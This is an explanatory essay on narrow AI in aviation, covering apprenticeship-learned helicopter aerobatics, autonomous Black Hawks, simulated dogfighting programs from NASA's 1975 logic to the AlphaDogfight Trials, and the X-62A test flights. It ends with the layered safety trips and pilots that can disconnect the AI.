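For these flights, people specified by hand the path the helicopter should follow. The funnels were as good as an expert's, but the researchers rated the flips and rolls as novice level. The tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, failed every time. Nobody could write down a path for it that a real helicopter could fly.

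Abbeel and colleagues solved the problem with apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Their expert was Garett Oku, a radio-control pilot. The method has five steps.

**A rough flight model.** Oku flew for about 20 minutes while a computer recorded the helicopter's movements and the control inputs 100 times a second. The researchers used the data to fit simple equations for how the helicopter accelerates. The one for rolling is

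ṗ = B·p + C·u + D + w

where p is how fast the helicopter is rolling, ṗ is how quickly that rate is changing, u is the sideways position of the stick and w is random noise. The recordings determine three numbers. B measures how much the air resists the roll, C how strongly the helicopter responds to the stick, and D is a constant offset. The equations assume that each control affects only one kind of movement, which the researchers knew to be false. They worked well for hovering, even upside down, but in violent manoeuvres the predicted vertical acceleration could be wrong by as much as 3g, three times the pull of gravity.

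Oku then flew the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so. None was perfect, but the mistakes differed from one attempt to the next, so together the attempts gave a good idea of what he was trying to do. Simple averaging would not recover the intended path, because Oku flew some parts faster in one attempt than in another, and an average of several real flights may be a path that no helicopter can follow.

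The program instead treated each recording as a distorted copy of one ideal flight:

recorded moment = matching moment of the ideal flight + slow drift + noise

The algorithm had to estimate both the ideal flight and which moments in the recordings matched, so it guessed one, used the guess to improve the other, and repeated this many times. The matching technique came from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. The ideal flight had to agree with the flight model, after the model was corrected for its consistent errors on the recordings. Oku could also add advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place.

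The rough model was poor mainly because it left out the moving air around the helicopter, which is very hard to measure. But the air does much the same thing each time the helicopter reaches the same point in the same manoeuvre, so the researchers fitted a separate model for every moment of the flight, giving most weight to data from around that moment. Data recorded t seconds away received a weight of exp(−t²/σ²), with σ usually between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from one second away count 37% as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away about 2%.

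The program received a reward that fell as the helicopter strayed from the ideal path or moved its controls too much or too abruptly. Twenty times a second, it worked out the best control movements for the next two seconds, carried out the first of them and replanned from wherever the helicopter now was. This helped in wind. During one tic-toc, a gust pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, which a fixed plan could not have managed.

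After each flight, the researchers added the new data to the model. On the first of two full aerobatic displays, the root-mean-square position error fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75.

The helicopters flew loops, continuous flips and rolls, knife-edge passes and fast backward funnels. They also flew a tic-toc on the first attempt with the learned path, and linked such moves into whole displays without stopping to hover. The flights followed the ideal path more consistently than Oku's, and Oku agreed that the program flew better than he had in the demonstrations. The researchers could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

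They also taught the program to land with the engine off, an emergency manoeuvre called autorotation. As the helicopter sinks, air rushing up through the rotor keeps it turning, and just above the ground the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down. The program glided down at 5 metres a second, began to slow 9 metres up, and aimed to be almost still at half a metre. It made 25 such landings, all gentle and without damage.

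This is strong evidence that controlling a very difficult aircraft does not require general intelligence in the machine. The program could do nothing except make one helicopter follow a path. Nobody could write down the path for a tic-toc, but Oku's demonstrations specified the goal well enough for a machine. So a task may be bounded even if people can only demonstrate it and can't describe it.

The machine was narrow in other ways too. It relied on cameras and a computer on the ground to track its position and do the calculating, and a safety pilot held a switch to leave the program in control. It could not see obstacles. When the researchers wanted it to fly chaos, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning at about 320 degrees a second, the existing method failed, and they had to redesign the controller to treat the spin separately. Oku could fly aerobatics with a helicopter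 he had never seen before, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*. Abbeel and colleagues argue that the difference is smaller than it sounds, because human pilots also need a short time to adjust to a changed aircraft, and their program could adjust to modest changes by learning from new flights.

Later researchers reduced the dependence on people. A good pilot seldom gets into bad positions, so demonstrations rarely show how to recover from them. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) used a simulated helicopter to compare the Stanford approach, which used the expert only at the start, with one that kept collecting expert examples as the program improved. The second approach did better and eventually outperformed the expert, which in this test was a computer controller.

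In *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (2020), Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues trained a four-rotor drone without a human demonstrator. It learned entirely in simulation by imitating a controller that had access to information no real drone would have. The real drone then flew barrel rolls and loops using only its onboard sensors and computer. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drone that repeatedly flew upside down through a moving gate. Small drones are simpler than helicopters, so these results tell us more about the training method than about the difficulty of flying the aircraft.

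### Full-size helicopters

A full-size helicopter has to cope with trees, wires and rough ground, which the Stanford helicopters never encountered. In 2010, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Piasecki Aircraft flew one that detected obstacles, steered around them and chose its own landing site. From late 2011 until 2014, the US Marine Corps used uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry cargo to bases in Afghanistan. People decided what the K-MAX carried and where it went. It mostly followed routes they had programmed, and operators on the ground watched the flights and could take over.

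The US Army's Black Hawk, a transport helicopter for about a dozen soldiers, came next. DARPA's ALIAS programme aimed to build a removable kit that automates flying in existing aircraft. Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026) reports that in 2022 a Black Hawk completed a 30-minute mission with nobody in the cockpit. In a 2025 exercise, a National Guard soldier used a touchscreen tablet to have one carry a 2,900-pound water trailer slung underneath, deciding what the helicopter should do while the automation flew it. AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* adds that the soldier was not a pilot, and that the exercise included simulated medical evacuations.

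In March 2026, the Army received its own test aircraft, the H-60Mx, which can fly with or without pilots. *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2026) reports that its maker, Sikorsky, had already tested an earlier version for hundreds of flight hours. The U.S. Army (2026) said the system could manage everything from take-off to landing, but the Army had yet to test how the aircraft performs on its own in complex, realistic missions. AVweb lists low visibility among the conditions still to be tested.

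The most recent flights, on 19 November 2026 in Tennessee, used a different converted Black Hawk, the RUC-60 made by Near Earth Autonomy. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet, avoided obstacles using a long-range laser sensor, and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators on the ground directed the missions and once, from more than 45 nautical miles away, told the helicopter to hold. The company is designing it to carry 8,000 pounds of cargo without a crew or a constant radio link.

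The Army is still buying ordinary helicopters. Shephard's *New US Army UH-60M Black Hawk order bridges uncertain path to MV-75* reports a $234 million order for 16 standard Black Hawks. The order is weak evidence that the software falls short, because it also keeps the production line going until a replacement aircraft arrives. According to AVweb, the Army also plans to cut thousands of aviation jobs in the 2026 and 2027 financial years while making more use of autonomous aircraft.

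### A casualty evacuation under fire

A single evacuation mission shows that a helicopter pilot's job involves more than flying. Suppose two wounded soldiers are lying beside a farm track, their squad is sheltering behind a wall, and someone is shooting from a line of trees. There is no prepared landing site. The table lists the subtasks of the evacuation and marks which ones machines have done.

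| Subtask | Automated by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the rescue is worth risking a helicopter | No |
| Take off and fly to the area | Yes, on full-size Black Hawks |
| Fly low, avoiding hills and obstacles | Yes, in tests |
| Stay out of the line of fire on the way in | Not part of these tests |
| Find ground flat and clear enough to land on | Yes, in tests |
| Judge whether the site is safe from the enemy | No |
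| Land | Yes, but low visibility still needs testing |
| Load the wounded and care for them in flight | No |
| Decide whether to wait, leave or try again | No |
| Land safely if the engine fails | Yes, on a model helicopter |
| Fly to the hospital and land | Yes, on full-size Black Hawks |

Nearly all the subtasks that machines have done involve controlling the aircraft or measuring the ground. The remaining subtasks mostly depend on what people are doing or might do. Simulated helicopter pilots built on Soar, a reasoning program, made some mission decisions in the 1990s, but not in a real aircraft with real casualties.

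The subtasks also affect one another. The flattest part of the field may be the part the gunman can see best. A human pilot might accept an awkward slope behind a barn, or land in the open because a soldier is bleeding badly and has only minutes left. A program that scores landing sites on slope and obstacles would choose the flat ground. Engineers could add exposure to enemy fire to the score, and this would work if the program knew where the enemy was, but under fire the squad may have only a rough idea.

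Someone on the ground can supply part of the missing judgement, as the soldier with the tablet did in 2025. A squad leader could mark the barn as the landing place and leave the approach to the helicopter. Squads already guide human pilots in by radio, so the job would be familiar. But a human pilot can also see muzzle flashes that the squad has missed and turn away. With nobody in the cockpit, the squad leader has to notice them and warn the helicopter before it lands, while also directing the squad's fire and helping with the wounded.

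## One-on-one air combat in simulation

In a gun duel between two fighters, each pilot tries to point a gun at the other from close range without giving the opponent the same chance. The duel leaves out most of what makes a casualty evacuation hard. There are no wounded soldiers to reach and no squad under fire, and both pilots know who the enemy is.

A duel between two aircraft is close to a bounded task, because people can write down nearly everything that matters in it. The goal is to shoot down the other aircraft and survive. The permitted actions are movements of the stick, pedals and throttle. The relevant information is mostly where the two aircraft are, how fast they are moving and which way they point, and the laws of flight limit what either can do next. In a real fight, the sun may hide the opponent, fuel may run low, or a second enemy may turn up, but a simulator can leave these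 out.

### Turning and energy

A fighter's gun points straight ahead, so the pilot aims it by turning the whole aircraft. In a level turn, the pilot banks and pulls back on the stick until the wings produce more lift than the aircraft weighs. The load factor, n, is lift divided by weight, so a 9 g turn has n = 9. Part of the lift holds the aircraft up, and the rest, √(n²−1) times the weight, pulls it round the circle. This gives two formulas:

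turn rate = g√(n²−1)/V

turn radius = V²/(g√(n²−1))

V is the speed in metres per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The turn rate is in radians per second, and a radian is about 57 degrees.

At 200 m/s and 9 g, √(n²−1) is about 8.94, so the aircraft turns at 0.44 radians (about 25 degrees) a second in a circle with a radius of about 456 metres. A full circle takes a little over 14 seconds.

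Suppose 200 m/s is the lowest speed at which the wings can produce 9 g. Flying faster or slower than that usually makes the turn worse. At 300 m/s, the pilot's body and the airframe still limit the turn to 9 g, so the turn rate drops to about 17 degrees a second and the radius grows to more than a kilometre. At 100 m/s, the wings produce only a quarter of the lift, enough for 2.25 g, and the turn rate drops to about 11 degrees a second.

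Hard turns also use up energy, which pilots measure with specific excess power:

P = V(T−D)/W

An aircraft's specific excess power is the rate at which it could climb without losing speed. It equals V(T − D)/W, where V is speed, T is thrust, D is drag and W is weight. A fighter that weighs 100 kilonewtons and flies at 200 m/s, with 110 kilonewtons of thrust and 60 of drag, has a specific excess power of 200 × (110 − 60)/100, or 100 m/s. If a hard turn raises drag to 160 kilonewtons, the figure falls to −100 m/s, and the pilot has to give up 100 metres of height or about 5 m/s of speed every second. Much of the skill in a duel lies in judging when a better angle now is worth having less energy later.

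Reaction time matters when aircraft turn quickly. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, put the average human visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. If an opponent begins a 25-degree-a-second turn without warning, a pilot who takes 0.25 seconds to respond falls about 6 degrees behind. Good pilots reduce this lag by anticipating moves, but they can't anticipate all of them.

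### Manuals and pursuit games

Around 1960 John Boyd, an instructor at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, wrote *Aerial Attack Study*, which set out the attacks open to a pilot in a duel, the defender's possible replies and the attacker's answers to those. He and the mathematician Thomas Christie later used specific excess power to compare fighters at each speed and altitude. This work showed that much of the skill of dogfighting could be written down, but Boyd was writing for pilots, who could recognise when a situation he described had arisen.

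Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had taken a more abstract approach in 1951 by studying pursuit-evasion games. In these games, a pursuer steers to minimize the time to capture, and an evader steers to maximize it. A solution gives each player a steering rule such that neither can do better by switching to another while the opponent's rule stays the same. In one of Isaacs's examples, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian, who is slower than the car but can turn more sharply.

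A dogfight is harder to solve than a pursuit with fixed roles, because each aircraft is both pursuer and evader. *A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system* (Shinar, Siegel and Gold, 1989) describes a missile duel as one game between the two aircraft plus a separate pursuit game for each missile. Game theory treats a duel as a problem that could have a best strategy, but finding that strategy took too much computing to be useful in flight. When NASA wanted a computer opponent for pilots in the late 1960s, programs that looked for the best strategy could not keep up with a realistic fight.

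### NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic

NASA's Langley Research Center opened a dogfight simulator in 1971. Each of its two 40-foot-wide spheres held a cockpit and a projected image of the other aircraft. Researchers wanted an opponent that would fly consistently, so that pilots' varying form would not distort comparisons between aircraft designs. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes the one that the company Decision Science built for Langley.

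The engineers gave up the idea of having the program fly textbook manoeuvres for three reasons. They would have had to rewrite the program for every new aircraft. The textbooks were also too vague to code. One told pilots to use a manoeuvre called the high-speed yo-yo "when it becomes apparent" that they can't stay inside the defender's turn. And fighter pilots told the engineers that they rarely finish a textbook manoeuvre, because the opponent keeps moving.

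The program instead repeated a short cycle throughout the fight:

1. It fitted a curve through three recent positions of the opponent, typically a second apart, and extended the curve two to four seconds ahead.
2. It calculated where its own aircraft would be after each of several simple trial manoeuvres. Each was a combination of bank angle, load factor and thrust.
3. It scored every trial manoeuvre with a list of yes-or-no questions, typically 15.
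4. It flew the manoeuvre with the highest score.

The questions included whether the opponent would be in front, whether the opponent would be visible, and whether either aircraft would be in a position to fire. The last one compared the two aircraft's energy. The score was

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₅a₁₅

where each a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is a weight that shows how much the question matters. Suppose a tight level turn earns 11 yeses and a climbing turn earns nine. With every weight set to 1, the program flies the level turn. If the user raises the weight on the energy question to 4, and only the climbing turn earns a yes on it, the climbing turn wins by 12 to 11.

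Burgin and colleagues found that the program won most of its fights against experienced fighter pilots. The 1975 version received only the opponent's positions and had to estimate the opponent's speed and attitude. Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, tested one version with a very complete model of the aircraft and another with a much simpler one, and both "competed extremely well" against highly trained pilots. Narrow programs therefore matched good pilots in simulated duels about 45 years before the AlphaDogfight Trials.

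In *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Programming Techniques to Tactical Guidance*, McManus and Goodrich (1989) found that when the opponent had a clear advantage, the program often flew "kamikaze" manoeuvres, giving the opponent one or more clear shots while the program moved to a better position. It would have been shot down before it could use that position. The program used a single set of weights for both attack and defence. It was good at getting behind an opponent, but the few manoeuvres it considered were too coarse to hold a steady aim.

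McManus and Goodrich built a successor that used written rules to decide whether the situation was aggressive, defensive, neutral or evasive, then applied a different set of weights for each. It also had more than 40 trial manoeuvres instead of five to nine. They tested it in nine 60-second fights whose starting positions favoured the other side. The old program, flying from the weaker side against a copy of itself, shot down 0.75 aircraft for each one it lost. The new one shot down 1.5.

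The engineers also had to adjust how often the new program made decisions. Deciding every half-second helped it keep its aim, but in neutral positions it made the aircraft thrash about, so they lengthened the interval there to a full second. In both cases the program improved because people noticed a fault and changed it between fights.

### ALPHA against Gene Lee

ALPHA, a program that the company Psibernetix developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, became well known in 2016 for beating Gene Lee, a retired air force colonel. ALPHA flew four aircraft against two, with missiles and beyond visual range, so these fights were not duels.

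ALPHA was a fuzzy rule-based system, in which a condition can be partly true. One rule was to fire if confidence in the shot was moderate and the mission's shots so far had been very accurate. The engineers divided the problem among many small sets of rules for tasks such as firing, evading and assessing the threat to each aircraft. A learning program then improved the system by producing a population of versions, running each one in the simulator, scoring the results and building the next population from them. A version lost points for every moment its aircraft spent in danger, even if the enemy never hit them.

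Ernest and Cohen report that Lee easily beat the laboratory's previous program. Against the mature version of ALPHA, Lee never scored a kill and was shot down every time. ALPHA's side had twice as many aircraft, but its missiles had a shorter range and only Lee's side had a supporting radar aircraft. Lee had controlled or flown in thousands of intercepts and taught adversary tactics, but was a career air battle manager, who directs fighters, rather than a fighter pilot. Lee had also helped the company develop ALPHA's tactics.

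ALPHA's wins matter because its task was messier than a gun duel. Its data came from simulated sensors, with noise and possible failures, and it wasn't told how many enemies it faced. A set of rules running on one core of an ordinary processor still handled this well. ALPHA could reassess the whole situation every 6.5 milliseconds, about 38 times in the quarter of a second that a pilot may need to react. However, one expert's defeats in a lopsided scenario don't show that ALPHA was better than fighter pilots in general.

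### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which would later fly AI agents in a real jet. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account. Eight teams competed without prize money: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

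The simulator used a detailed open-source model of how an F-16 flies and ran much faster than real time. Fifty times per simulated second, a program received the state of the fight and sent back settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the rules. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. The damage per second was

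(3000 − d)/2500

where d is the distance in feet. Close shots therefore counted for much more, with a rate of 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.4 at 2,000. A fight ended when either aircraft had no health left, when one dropped below 1,000 feet, or after 300 seconds, which made it a draw. The two-degree cone shows why reaction time mattered so much, since a quarter-second delay can cost three times its width.

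The laboratory also wrote opponents for the teams to practise against.

| Opponent | Behaviour | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Flies straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Makes small, timed changes of height and speed | An aircraft in a simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognises the state of the fight and gives a scripted response | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Learned by self-play, without human input | An expert pilot |

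To train its most advanced opponents, the laboratory kept a library of their past versions. The newest version fought the older ones, facing the stronger ones more often, and joined the library once it won often enough. The variety kept it from learning tricks that worked against only one opponent. The engineers also started with an easier task and made it harder in steps, because an untrained version almost never gets a shot and so receives almost no reward to learn from.

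The competition had three main events, in November 2019, January 2020 and August 2020. At the first two, the teams' programs fought the laboratory's. By January, after four months' work, the leading programs were flying manoeuvres that resembled basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves of a dogfight. After a practice tournament in May, the finals were held online from 18 to 20 August. They began with fights against the laboratory's programs and a round-robin among the teams. The top four then played matches of 20 fights each. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13-2 and Heron beat Aurora 17-2, counting only fights that ended in a kill. Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16-4 in the final.

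Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning and could practise against the opponents the laboratory supplied. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and highly accurate gun attacks from the front.

The last opponent Heron's agent faced was an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger wore a virtual reality headset that showed the cockpit, with an icon pointing towards the opponent when it was out of view. The five fights started from neutral positions at various heights. The agent won all of them, mostly with quick kills at the merge, the moment when two aircraft pass each other. In the fifth fight, Banger survived longer by manoeuvring sharply up and down instead of turning in the same plane of motion as the agent.

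### Lockheed Martin's three specialists

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5-0. Pope and colleagues explain how it worked. It had three policies that could each fly a whole fight, trained for different styles:

- The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent, into a region where nothing the opponent does can shake off the pursuer. Pilots picture this region as a cone spreading from the tail, about 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet.
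- The aggressive shooter went for close shots, which do the most damage, from any direction including head-on. This could leave it open to a counterattack.
- The conservative shooter valued shots at any range equally, so it accepted less damage per shot to keep a good firing position.

Ten times a second, a fourth policy, the selector, chose which of the three should fly based on the state of the fight. Against each opponent in the team's evaluation, the selector did at least as well as the best single policy, and against many it did much better. The version the team entered won 191 of 300 test fights and lost 57.

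The team produced the different styles by giving each policy a different reward. A shooter's reward was the sum of four parts. It gained for having the opponent in its sights, and lost for being in the opponent's sights, for flying too near the 1,000-foot floor and for pointing away from the opponent. The last part was

−(θ/180)^(4/9)

where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. Because the exponent is below 1, the last few degrees count most. Closing the angle from 90 degrees to 80 improves the reward by about 0.04, and closing it from 10 degrees to 0 improves it by about 0.28. The team adjusted the rewards repeatedly after experts, including a former pilot, had watched replays, so some of the agent's skill came from people.

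Training began with easy scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent. By the end it had faced 30 opponents besides itself, and it fought most often against those that were still beating it. Each of the three flying policies took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

Two training choices may have hurt PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's agent, in the final against Heron. To give the shooters more practice in gun range, the team had made the aircraft ten times harder to shoot down, so that fights lasted longer. It had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the information the agent used. Pope and colleagues suspect that these choices taught the agent to value a good position for the next exchange over immediate damage. PHANG-MAN tended to break off its attack at about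 800 feet, while Heron's agent kept closing in. By the damage formula, an aircraft that holds its aim through a steady head-on approach does 23% of its damage in the last 300 feet before the 500-foot limit. PHANG-MAN had the opponent in its sights 7% more than Heron's agent did, but from further away, and Heron's agent often finished with little health left. PHANG-MAN could not correct its habit during the final because it had stopped learning.

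The team also found that the same network's outputs differed by about a millionth on different graphics chips, perhaps because the chips round numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, the differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. Rounding the inputs and outputs solved the problem.

### What made the task bounded

Several features of the trials kept the task bounded:

- A gun was the only weapon, and it needed no ammunition. There were no missiles to dodge and no decoys.
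- Each fight had a single opponent, flying the same type of aircraft. Everything else in the sky was irrelevant.
- The programs received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor errors.
- The agents did not learn during the match. They needed a strategy that would last for a few short fights, and the pilot had little time to find a weakness in it.
- A dangerous pass cost nothing. Neither a near miss nor a collision was among the ways in which a fight could end.

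The last of these favoured Heron's style. Two aircraft flying at each other, each at 200 m/s, close from 3,000 feet to 500 in just under two seconds and would collide less than 0.4 seconds later. A pilot who needs a quarter of a second to react has almost no time to swerve. US training rules therefore forbid head-on gun attacks, so Banger had practised for years under rules the agent did not have to follow. Pope and colleagues argue that their agent's more cautious style would suit real fights better, because real pilots have to think about getting home.

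### What pilots objected to

*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written by a Spanish EF-18 instructor pilot for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked research centre, objects that the software received the opponent's flight data directly. A pilot has to work it out from what the eyes and instruments show, and real data are often missing or wrong. The paper also points out that the software ran on a rack of computers that would not fit in a fighter, and questions how it would cope with situations that call for intuition.

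The objection about information is strong, because the 5-0 result doesn't show how much of Heron's advantage came from better decisions and how much from perfect data, instant reactions and steady aim. It also applies beyond the trials. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that agents in DARPA's later flights still received the opponent's data instead of sensing it. But the objection cannot explain why Heron beat the other programs, which had the same data. NASA's 1975 program, which received only positions, also won most of its fights against experienced pilots.

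The objection about the computers is weaker, because training an agent often takes far more computing power than running it. The question about intuition bears on whether a dogfight program could be trusted in a real war. So far there is little reason to trust agents of this kind there, because in later tests they struggled against an easier threat than the one they had trained on.

The organisers could reply that the trials were not meant to settle most of these objections. DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, whether companies outside the usual defence contractors would contribute, and whether a competition would speed up the work. DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three. They acknowledge that the programs had some unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information, and say that the aim is for AI to fight alongside pilots. On this view, the organisers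 largely accept the objections as reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of war.

The sample was also small. A program evenly matched with a pilot would win all five fights about 3% of the time, assuming no draws, so the sweep is unlikely to be luck. Two programs, trained separately by different companies, each won all five. But both matches were against graduates of one course who were using unfamiliar equipment, and a pilot with a month to study Heron's agent might have done better.

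In this game, the programs played better than an expert human without having general intelligence. Heron's agent won without being able to land its aircraft, read an order or tell an airliner from a bomber. A one-on-one gun duel therefore does not require a mind as broad as a pilot's, though one could still argue that a duel with perfect information and no fear of collision is not really a dogfight.

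## From simulation to real aircraft

Heron's agent won its duels in a simulator that supplied perfect data and ignored collisions. A real jet differs from its simulator in many small ways, and a program that has learned to exploit the simulator may fly the jet badly. Engineers call this loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. If the gap is wide, the 5-0 result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in real air combat.

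### Where the gap comes from

Four kinds of difference matter for an aircraft:

- The simulated physics leaves something out, such as the air that a helicopter's rotor has already stirred up.
- Data reach the program later, or less often, than they did in training.
- Real sensors make errors and sometimes fail.
- The simulator allowed things that no air force would. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations in which AI agents beat human pilots had no rule against overloading the airframe.

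A program that gets new data too infrequently can miss a gunshot. If its aircraft turns at 25 degrees a second and data arrives ten times a second, the nose swings 2.5 degrees between updates, which is more than the width of the two-degree firing cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials. At the 50 updates a second used in the trials, the nose swings only half a degree.

When a program trained in simulation fails in real flight, engineers may not know which difference between the two caused the failure. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone whose first real flights went badly. Telemetry in early flights arrived 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. The researchers also suspected the system that located the target. To test the controller alone, they sent the drone after a virtual target, which it could intercept. One problem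 remained from training, where engagements had ended at interception. The real drone flew on through the virtual target, and in several flights it then turned violently to find it again.

Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring the real machine and correcting the simulator, as the Stanford helicopter group did after each flight. They can also vary the simulator on purpose, a method called domain randomisation. If the best estimate of an aircraft's drag is 10, the simulator might pick a new value between 7 and 13 for each practice flight, and vary properties such as mass and engine response in the same way. The program has to find a way of flying that works across the whole range, which the engineers hope includes the real aircraft. This usually reduces performance, because a way of flying that must suit many aircraft can't push any one of them to its limit.

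In a third approach, the learned program does not have to handle the difficult physics. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) describes an air combat simulator in which the program chooses only a heading, height, speed and moment to fire, and a conventional controller written for each type of aircraft moves the control surfaces. A program trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four aircraft it had never flown. But people had adapted the controller to each aircraft, and all of the fights were simulated.

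### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's own agents fought one-on-one beyond-visual-range engagements against a simulated adversary, and agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew dogfights against simulated aircraft controlled by other AI programs. Because the opponents and weapons were simulated, these flights tested whether the agents could handle a real jet, but not whether they could fly safely near a real opponent.

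The agents could handle the jet. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran Air Combat Evolution, found no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations. In an example from Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, pilots complained that the company's AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. The scoring in the AlphaDogfight Trials had encouraged the same aggressive approach.

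In September 2023, the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot for two weeks. It progressed from defensive flying to attacks and nose-to-nose passes, and started some fights at a disadvantage. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in a little over a second. By then the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

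These fights also had different rules from the simulated ones. Shield AI lists a minimum height of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Under the damage formula of the AlphaDogfight Trials, an aircraft that holds its aim through a steady head-on approach does 36% of its damage between 1,000 feet and the 500-foot limit. An agent with Heron's style would therefore have had to give up the part of the attack where it was strongest.

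DARPA and the Air Force have not published the win-loss record. Hefron and Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, declined to give it when they announced the dogfights in April 2024. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials cited national security. Valpiani said the agents "performed well in general", and Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose. The figures Shield AI gives, a kill rate above 90% when starting on the attack and losses below 10% when starting on the defence, were targets its agents had to meet before flying, not results from the air.

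The flights are good evidence that a learned program can control a fighter safely in a hard manoeuvring fight, but without the record of wins and losses they can't show that it fights as well as a pilot. According to Defense News, Hefron said the purpose was to show that such agents can be tested safely, so the secrecy doesn't suggest that the agents lost.

The X-62A also did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries, as Search, a test pilot for uncrewed aircraft, pointed out in 2025. The agents received the opponent's flight data, so the programme hardly tested sensor error, the third difference listed above.

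Later in 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin used the X-62A for a project called Have Remy, which trained agents to dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage of about half a dozen live flights against simulated missiles. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and took over again once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or broken a safety limit.

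The agents mostly did what pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A pilot would rarely turn this way, partly because it is so unpleasant, but an agent is not trained to avoid discomfort unless its designers penalise it. The participants concluded that the skills had transferred to the real jet. They did not judge the project by how many missiles the agents escaped, because in some scenarios escape was impossible.

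### Who can stop the AI

On the X-62A, a dangerous command from an agent had to get past several barriers:

1. Engineers built some safety rules into the training, so that the agent would seldom give such a command.
2. The software that connects the agents to the jet applied training rules and safety protocols. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that ran the AlphaDogfight arena, wrote it.
3. A system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s, monitored more than 200 limits on the aircraft's flight. When the jet neared one of them, the system disconnected the agent, steadied the aircraft and handed control to a person.
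4. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit and could disconnect the agent at any time.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still look bad for a moment before they improve. Gray said the trips allowed every test flight to be rated low risk, even with "completely unproven robots" at the controls. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but the trips are separate from that switch, so we can't infer from this how often they cut in.

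The barriers were necessary because testing alone can't prove a learned program safe. Ordinary testing might take hundreds of billions of hours, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022). It is easier to leave the program unproven and surround it with simple code that people can check, which engineers call run-time assurance. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft under machine-learned control as fit to fly.

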